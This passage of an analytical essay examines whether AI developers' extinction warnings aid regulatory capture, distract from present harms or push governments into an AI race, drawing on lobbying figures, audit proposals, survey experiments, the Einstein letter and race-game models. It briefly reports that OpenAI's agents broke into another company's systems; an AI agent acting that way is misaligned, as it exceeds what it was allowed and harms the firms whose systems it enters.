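Anthropic's record fits the accusation best. It already published a safety policy and reports on its models, so laws such as SB 53 required little new work from it and may have required more from its less careful competitors. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law for this reason. But the competitors that would have to catch up are mostly Meta, Google and Musk's xAI, and having to publish a safety framework will not lose any of them much business. A law that forced companies to delay dangerous models would matter far more, but none of the laws that passed does this.

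It is also unclear how much warnings contributed to these laws. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored SB 1047, and Senator Scott Wiener introduced both that bill and SB 53. People who feared catastrophe therefore helped to put such rules on the agenda. The developers' own warnings are harder to connect to the laws. Pritzker signed the Illinois law two months before the alarms of September 2026. Newsom cited "recent incidents" when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that month, but Anthropic had endorsed the bills before Coxon resigned. Politicians also had an electoral reason to act. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI.

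### Where the political money went

Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single light national framework instead of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

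These sums come to $190 million against strong state regulation and $20 million for safeguards. They date from the start of the 2026 campaign and leave out smaller donors on both sides. Still, it would be strange for so much of the industry's money to go towards preventing safety rules if the industry as a whole thought those rules would protect it from competition. Anthropic's donation is consistent with both the accusation against it and its stated reason for giving.

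The same imbalance exists among lobbyists. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. MacCleery (2026) reports in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI law, which lost its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its requirement for impact assessments.

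### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what AI companies wanted from policy and how they tried to get it, then sorted the answers by type of outcome and type of influence.

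Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two doubted that this was happening. One said that developers had not yet made money from their products, so they had no market to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. The $2 million of compliance costs in the earlier example would add only 0.2 per cent to that cost.

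The experts saw influence over the agenda as the industry's most important tool. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and 10 for influence over academic research. Some thought voluntary measures, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set the starting point for regulation. But the arguments they most associated with lobbyists were against regulation, on the grounds that it would slow innovation or hand victory to China.

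Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Their views are informed opinion from a small sample, chosen partly for convenience and interviewed before the fight over SB 1047. One of their reasons no longer holds, because Anthropic's revenue has grown so much that it now has a large market to protect.

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reached a similar result from different evidence. It searched news articles published around major AI events and found 249 instances of companies influencing policy. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires AI. Fear of extinction was not among the leading justifications, though the counts are a rough guide because reporters don't see most lobbying.

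Warnings could still help companies get weak rules. Kayser-Bril points out that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He adds that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months afterwards. There is no evidence that one of these events caused the next, and lobbying is a more direct explanation. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies lobbying to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for its stricter duties. The French developer Mistral, which released open models and did not appeal to fear of extinction, lobbied for an exemption that would have covered its models.

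### Rules they write and auditors they choose

Some critics make the narrower charge that AI companies ask for regulation in order to decide what it contains, which could be true even if the companies don't want strict rules. In the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik compares them to Sam Bankman-Fried, who asked Congress in 2022 to put cryptocurrency under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That agency was overworked and short of money, while the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency.

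AI companies are well placed to do this because officials depend on them for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may then seek advice from the companies they mean to regulate.

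OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, it asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports, and said AI had recently become so much more capable that it now supported some state bills it had previously declined to endorse. Its agents' recent break-ins also gave it reason to expect regulation whatever it said. Diario TI reports that OpenAI wanted the duties to fall on a few developers with the resources to build the most capable models, and to spare start-ups and researchers, so its proposal was designed to avoid burdening small rivals.

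The choice of regulator is more open to suspicion. In June OpenAI proposed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the main overseer. Hiltzik doubts that CAISI could be independent, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium that works with the institute on standards. Membership gives companies access to officials, but that does not mean the companies control those officials.

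Three weeks after OpenAI's appeal, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed that each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all this. The accord has no legal force. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), a former official who negotiated binding agreements for the government's foreign investment committee noted that the signatories only "believe" they "should" take these steps. They use "will" when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

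The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post, noted that the signatories already had most of these controls and had publicly asked for more. But it argued that they would still benefit from a line about possibly turning the measures into law later. If that happened, the companies would already have written the rules and complied with them, while smaller developers would have to build the same teams from scratch.

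That could happen if Congress copied the accord without an exemption for small companies, but as it stands the accord raises nobody's costs. It is better evidence that companies will accept weak oversight when they can get it, though their influence is uncertain, because Trump might well have refused to regulate AI even if its makers had asked him to. He had already cancelled federal requirements to share safety tests and tried to block state AI laws. Two weeks before the lunch at which the executives signed, he wrote that AI's only necessary guardrail was a strong and smart president, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*.

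Audits would do more than promises, but only if auditors can be strict without losing income. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in most current proposals the developer chooses and pays the organisation that certifies it. These proposals include the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. To use invented figures, suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If reporting a serious failure would end the contract, honesty would cost the auditor $25 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will discover a lenient audit, the penalty for leniency must exceed $250 million to outweigh that loss. The essay suggests making developers buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates the danger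 loses its own money.

Giving the whole job to a government agency has its own dangers. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that a central regulator could be captured by AI companies, or by professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers and doctors. He prefers that private organisations licensed by the government oversee developers. Ball and Conrad Stosz, a former CAISI official, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security. So the demand for audits doesn't come only from developers, although some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if audits became compulsory.

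The proposal that most resembles what Stigler described is an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies agree to slow down together. Amodei asked for one in September as part of his call for a slower pace. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, opposes it in *Slippery slop*. She thinks product liability and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that Congress should add mandatory testing and independent supervision. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is normally illegal because it can keep prices high. But if advanced AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, the public would benefit from the slowdown too. A government could reduce the risk of abuse by setting the pace itself. Amodei had also called for binding regulation like that for cars and aircraft.

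Officials have not decided who would check the auditors. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that Trump created after the accord, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to verify their findings and enforce the law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. *Incumbent Advantage* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the task force, has described the companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors. His agency is investigating several of the companies that signed the accord.

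## Do warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

AI companies could gain from warnings even if no new regulation follows. Lawmakers, journalists and donors who are busy with extinction may have less time for discrimination, faked pornography or underpaid work, and companies would then avoid the cost of fixing these problems. Critics call this distraction. The 2023 *Nature* editorial made the charge famous, but some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said before ChatGPT's release that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing current issues.

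### What the critics say

When the Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied within days for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate.

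Bender and Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research, accuse the companies more directly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list are wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They argue that AI companies justify their talk of extinction with research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

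The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2024 blog post that companies use talk of extinction to look safety-conscious, while political leaders use it to cover their failure to deal with present problems (summarised in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). He said in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that his wider aim is for people to spend more time and money on today's most pressing problems.

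Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that developers would welcome the distraction because reducing bias, energy use and job losses takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike spending. He expected action against extinction to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost far less. He believed that most people who signed the 2023 extinction statement were genuinely worried, so his argument doesn't depend on their acting in bad faith.

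Calo's estimate of the cost looks too low now that OpenAI has halted training and shelved a model. But OpenAI did so after its agents broke into another company's systems, which is a present harm. Loss of control over AI was hypothetical when Calo wrote, but by 2026 some of the people studying it were investigating real break-ins.

Not everyone who makes the charge wants talk of extinction to stop. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it says superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when existing models already need urgent governance. It also complains of "outsized resources" going to the schools of thought that promote such concerns.

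### Testing the argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues wrote the distraction argument out formally so that they could test it. They pieced it together from many critics' remarks and don't claim that any one critic holds all of it. It has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
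2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI causes today.

They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, investment has soared | No evidence that it did | Not necessarily, since money could go to present problems too |
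| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly, but academics, politicians and campaigners are prominent too | More likely their existing power and money did | It could, but executives in many industries resist regulation |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to rely on other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

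Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index Report. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the boom coincided with talk of extinction, but say there is no evidence that the talk caused it. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, because it attracted investors to generative AI and the faster development that followed gave people more reason to worry. They add that some warnings are about people using AI to make biological weapons, which doesn't require an all-powerful machine that every company must race to build.

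This is a good reason not to assume that warnings caused the boom, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. ChatGPT could account for most of the $25.2 billion and warnings for a few per cent. A lack of evidence counts against an effect only if somebody has looked for it in a way that would probably have found it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that warnings raised investment. A good study would detect such an effect 80 per cent of the time if it existed, and would report one by mistake 5 per cent of the time if it didn't. If the study finds nothing, the chance that the effect exists falls to

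(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent.

If nobody has done the study, the chance remains 50 per cent. Swoboda and colleagues examined the critics' reasoning and did not study investors, so their finding should change the observer's estimate only a little, though it does show that critics have asserted something they haven't demonstrated. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which would look bad if the distraction argument were right, so the paper's reasoning deserves a careful check. Some of its other steps are weaker than the one about investment.

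The paper argues that companies care about present harms, citing Google, whose chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable". It also argues that they don't rely on talk of extinction, citing a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. But a company can apologise for an embarrassing product, or keep its staff quiet about specific problems, and still prefer to discuss extinction in public.

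The evidence about politicians is better. In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic harm. President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor has revoked, also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In both cases, politicians still acted on present harms, though we don't know what California's legislators would have done with the time they spent on SB 1047.

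A single one of the effects could be enough to distract people, so rejecting some of them doesn't refute the argument. Swoboda and colleagues therefore also question the second premise. They say that more attention to one problem doesn't always leave less for another. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

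A legislature's calendar shows why a fixed budget doesn't settle the matter. Let *E* be the hours it spends on extinction, *P* the hours on AI's present harms and *O* the hours on everything else. Then

*E* + *P* + *O* = total hours.

Calo is right that time and money are limited, so any increase in what goes to extinction must be matched by an equal decrease elsewhere. But the whole decrease could fall on subjects other than AI, such as farm subsidies. Present harms from AI could even get more time and money if legislators who came to hear about extinction became interested in AI generally. Calo's argument holds only if present harms get less.

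Calling the trade-off a distraction also assumes that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes each step in the reasoning of two publications that predicted superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Readers who reject those predictions will think any time spent on them is wasted, but readers who accept them could agree that *P* had fallen and still think the legislature had its priorities right.

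### Do frightening headlines make people care less about present harms?

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

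The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, the control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the last study asked about all three.

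The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. A positive number means that they gave a higher rating.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
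| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, luck alone would be expected to produce three or four P values below 0.05, so they adjusted the values upwards.

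The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they made people worry less about immediate harms. In February, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result favours the critics. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold for significance. The larger June study did not replicate the result, so it may have been chance, but the studies also differed. The June study included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement about a type of harm, while those in May rated one chosen at random.

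The researchers don't seem to have been hoping for a result that favored extinction warnings. Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this to mean that any bias she had was against such warnings. She also limited her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

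Five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage, and by 2024 many people in the control group had probably heard that AI might kill everyone. The questions about immediate harms also reminded participants of those harms. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, but an editor with only one free page has to choose which to cover.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy organisations, report that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. Public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If warnings about extinction don't hold the public's attention, they are unlikely to be drawing it away from those subjects.

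### News coverage and searches

Extinction stories don't seem to have dominated newspapers either. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, dated between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to summarize the negative effects each article described, then sorted the 47,731 summaries into six categories. Existential risks ranked fifth in coverage, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of only environmental risks.

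These rankings depend partly on how researchers draw the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covered six countries over the same period and combined socioeconomic and environmental risks into one category, which ranked first. Both studies missed most articles behind paywalls, so their results are weaker evidence about newspapers that officials may read by subscription.

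Media coverage of AI became more alarmed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted sentences about AI by the kind of situation their words evoke. The share that evoked a warning rose up to threefold, while the share describing someone already in a bad situation fell by 39%, which the researchers could not explain. Vague references to "AI risks" also became more common. This slightly resembles the shift critics describe, but the warnings could be about fraud rather than extinction, and total coverage of AI grew so much that a smaller share could still mean more articles about people already in bad situations.

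Swoboda and colleagues also rely on data Erich Grunewald gathered in 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. He compared Google searches from before and after that spring, when the pause letter and the extinction statement brought the risk into the news. Searches for AI ethics rose by 1.0 standard deviation and searches for algorithmic bias by 0.5, but searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

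Overall interest in AI was also rising, which could hide any distraction from present harms. After Grunewald adjusted for this, an increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches about AI ethics, but a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. These effects are small and come from a simple model that leaves out other possible causes, so they are weak evidence for either side. Some critics of extinction talk, including Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster around that time. Arguing against the warnings may have brought them an audience, though not necessarily one interested in bias.

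### Grants, careers and legislators' time

Funding for work on present harms continued after the warnings of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant worth about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group a three-year grant worth about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million to address AI's present harms, without saying over how long. Grants take months to arrange, so these figures don't rule out a later decline, and they are now three years old.

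They also provide little evidence about donors who might have funded either cause. Bristow and colleagues report that critics and defenders of existential risk research dispute whether there is an imbalance of resources. But an imbalance would not by itself be evidence of distraction. If a donor who cares only about extinction gives $10 million to prevent it, research on discrimination loses money only if that donor, or another who follows the same fashion, would otherwise have supported it. The useful evidence would be records from foundations that fund both kinds of work, showing which applications they turned down to fund work on extinction.

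The trade-off is more direct for careers, because a student who spends five years studying how to control superintelligence can't spend them studying biased hiring software. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". But some of those students might otherwise have taken ordinary software jobs and never worked on AI's social effects.

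At some government meetings, most of the discussion of risks has been about extinction. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming, because it needs international agreement, and leave local air pollution to national governments. This division of labour is sensible if national governments address the problems left to them.

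Critics can cite state legislation since then. The new laws for developers of the most powerful models largely target rare but severe harm, while Colorado's AI law lost its ban on algorithmic discrimination. But industry lobbying explains the loss of that ban more directly than fear of extinction does.

Researchers could test the claim by comparing a legislature that heard many warnings about extinction with a similar one that heard few. They would count the hours each spent on present harms before and after the warnings, and calculate

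effect of the warnings = (change in the legislature that heard many) − (change in the one that heard few).

Suppose the first legislature's time on present harms rose from 40 hours to 45 and the second's from 40 to 60 (these figures are also invented). Both spent more time on present harms, yet the estimated effect of the warnings is 5 − 20, or −15 hours. So a rise in attention to present harms doesn't prove that warnings don't distract from them. Researchers could get the hours from committee schedules, but it would be hard to find two legislatures that differed only in how much they had heard about extinction.

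## Do warnings push governments to race for advanced AI?

A government warned that AI could kill everyone might restrain the companies building it, or might decide that anything so powerful would win wars and try to get it first. Landau-Taylor expects the second response, with the research moving into military laboratories.

A warning pushes a government to race only if officials believe that AI will be decisive, suspect that a rival could build it first, and consider losing to that rival worse than the danger they were warned about. A warning about extinction can convince them that AI will be decisive. The other two beliefs usually come from elsewhere, such as intelligence reports or long-standing distrust of China.

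### The letter to Roosevelt

The usual precedent is a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed. Einstein (1939), *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, told Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was now almost certainly possible, that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to stay in touch with the physicists, secure uranium ore and find money to speed up their experiments. Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, replied that he had convened a board to investigate. The United States had built an atomic bomb by 1945.

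The letter may have had little to do with that. The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, points out that by early 1941 Roosevelt's uranium committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. The push came from Britain, where the similar MAUD Committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. Wellerstein adds, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the American committee's chairman did not pass on the British report. A British emissary, Mark Oliphant, eventually travelled to America and helped convince Vannevar Bush, who ran much of the country's wartime research. Bush took control of the work and accelerated it, and the army joined in late 1942.

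Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and the Naval Research Laboratory was looking into it, so a similar committee would probably have appeared anyway. He admits that this is speculative, and that the committee may have helped by involving scientists who would otherwise have done different war work.

The Nuclear Museum takes the opposite view, that there is "no doubt" the letter was "vital", and notes how quickly Roosevelt set up the committee. But the disagreement is about whether the committee led to the bomb, so its quick creation is weak evidence. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Grace, which also found that the committee did not appear to have caused the later acceleration. MIRI warns about AI, so it had a reason to welcome a finding that a famous warning did not backfire. The study also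 isn't independent of Wellerstein, since Grace interviewed him for it.

Technical results seem to have done more than warnings to push governments towards nuclear weapons. Szilard tried to interest the British authorities in chain reactions with a secret patent in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, and they declined to fund him. In 1939 he asked physicists not to publish their results on chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to MIRI, that paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. If AI is similar, a model that visibly works will do more to start a race than a warning about extinction.

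The comparison with AI also fails in some ways. Einstein wanted the government to go faster, whereas most people who warn about AI want it to slow down, so a government that races after hearing them is ignoring their advice. American officials feared a German bomb, but people who warn about loss of control say that a country's own AI could destroy it, which gives even the leading country a reason to hold back. And in 1939 there was no atomic bomb industry, so the government had to create one. AI companies already exist and have paying customers, so a government can speed up a race just by leaving them alone.

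Szilard was afraid of a German project that never came close to success. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the United States twice raced against an opponent that had decided not to compete. In 1942, Germany chose not to attempt its own Manhattan Project, and in 1958 the Soviet Union decided against the missile build-up that Americans were hurrying to match.

Wellerstein also explains why so many people believe the letter was decisive. After the war, the American government inserted it into many early copies of the Smyth Report, its published account of the project. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so his support made the bomb easier to defend. Officials who cite a warning may therefore be justifying something they had already decided to do.

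### Race rhetoric and a model of a race

Talking about a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the dangers of both the rhetoric and an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. They also discuss how researchers could respond and how people might describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

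Political leaders were using this language with little prompting from people who feared extinction. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) notes that in 2017 Vladimir Putin said the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. By 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. Leading in AI is a much broader aim than building superintelligence first, but it makes a government more receptive to the narrower one.

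The danger of a race depends on who is in it and what they stand to lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

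A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the researchers find that every team settles on

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or on complete safety if that number is 1 or more. These levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The following chances of disaster come from their formulas with μ set to 1.

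| Number of teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, a disaster is more likely when teams are more hostile to each other and, in most versions, when there are more teams. Surprisingly, information also raises the risk. The leading team takes fewer precautions if it knows that a rival is close behind, and teams are most cautious when they have no information.

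In this model, a warning does harm if it increases enmity. Someone who persuades American officials that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction moves *e* towards 1. A warning about accidents has no effect, because the model assumes that every team already knows exactly how much risk it takes by cutting corners. Real governments may underestimate that risk, in which case a warning could make them more careful. The model also assumes that every team is already racing, so it cannot show whether a warning would persuade a government to start racing.

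### A game between two states

A simpler game does let states stay out. Two states each choose whether to race for advanced AI or hold back, and their payoffs are in points invented for illustration. Racing takes 2 points off a state's payoff. A state that races alone wins a prize worth 10, which leaves it with 8. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize, so each ends up with 3 on average (half of 10, minus 2).

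| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **State A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If anyone races, there is also a chance, *p*, of a catastrophe that leaves both states with −100 instead of the amounts in the table. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if

8 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* > 0,

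which means that *p* must be below 8/108, or about 7.4 per cent. If the states think the prize is worth 30, the limit rises to 28/128, or about 21.9 per cent. A bigger prize makes a bigger risk look acceptable.

Below the limit, each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Above it, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither state gains by breaking away. But mutual racing remains stable too, because a state that drops out while its rival continues gives up its chance at the prize and is still exposed to the catastrophe.

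*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that both held back, but only if it can rely on the other. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and the prize is 10. If the rival holds back, racing leaves a state 2.8 points worse off, and if the rival races, joining in leaves it 2.7 points better off. Write *q* for the chance that the rival will hold back. Restraint is the better choice if

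*q* × 2.8 > (1 − *q*) × 2.7,

so a state needs to think its rival at least 49 per cent likely to hold back. If *p* is 20 per cent, 15 per cent is enough. Greater fear of a catastrophe means that states need less trust to avoid a race.

The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and two create a 13 per cent chance, each is better off dropping out even if the other continues, so racing by both is no longer a stable outcome.

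A warning that stresses AI's power therefore encourages racing, while one that stresses loss of control discourages it. If an official values the prize at 10 and puts the risk at 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 2.6 to him. If a warning raises his estimate of the risk to 10 per cent, that value falls to −2.8, and he will hold back if he trusts the rival to do the same. But if the same warning also convinces him that the prize is worth 30, racing alone is worth 15.2, and he is much keener to race than before.

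Warnings about extinction nearly always present AI as both powerful and dangerous, because an AI must be very powerful to kill everyone. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that officials should not accept one claim without the other, because AI would give a state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. The paper adds that rivals might attack to stop such a project, and that whoever completed it would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race would be bad even for the probable winner. It accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but considers such certainty implausible because deterrence and cooperation can change what the opponent does.

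Officials who reason this way will find a race less attractive the more powerful they think AI is. Others may believe only the part of the warning about AI's power, much as Ng thinks investors do.

Role-playing exercises suggest that fear of losing can cause a war as well as a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. States that were falling behind often attacked before a rival could deploy its system, even when the rival had worked seriously to make it safe. They feared permanent domination more than an accident. People playing China tended to put safety first, and those playing companies were the most reckless. The players were guessing how governments would behave, so this is weak evidence about how China would act, but it shows how easily people in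 such a contest come to think attacking is reasonable.

### Washington and London before 2026

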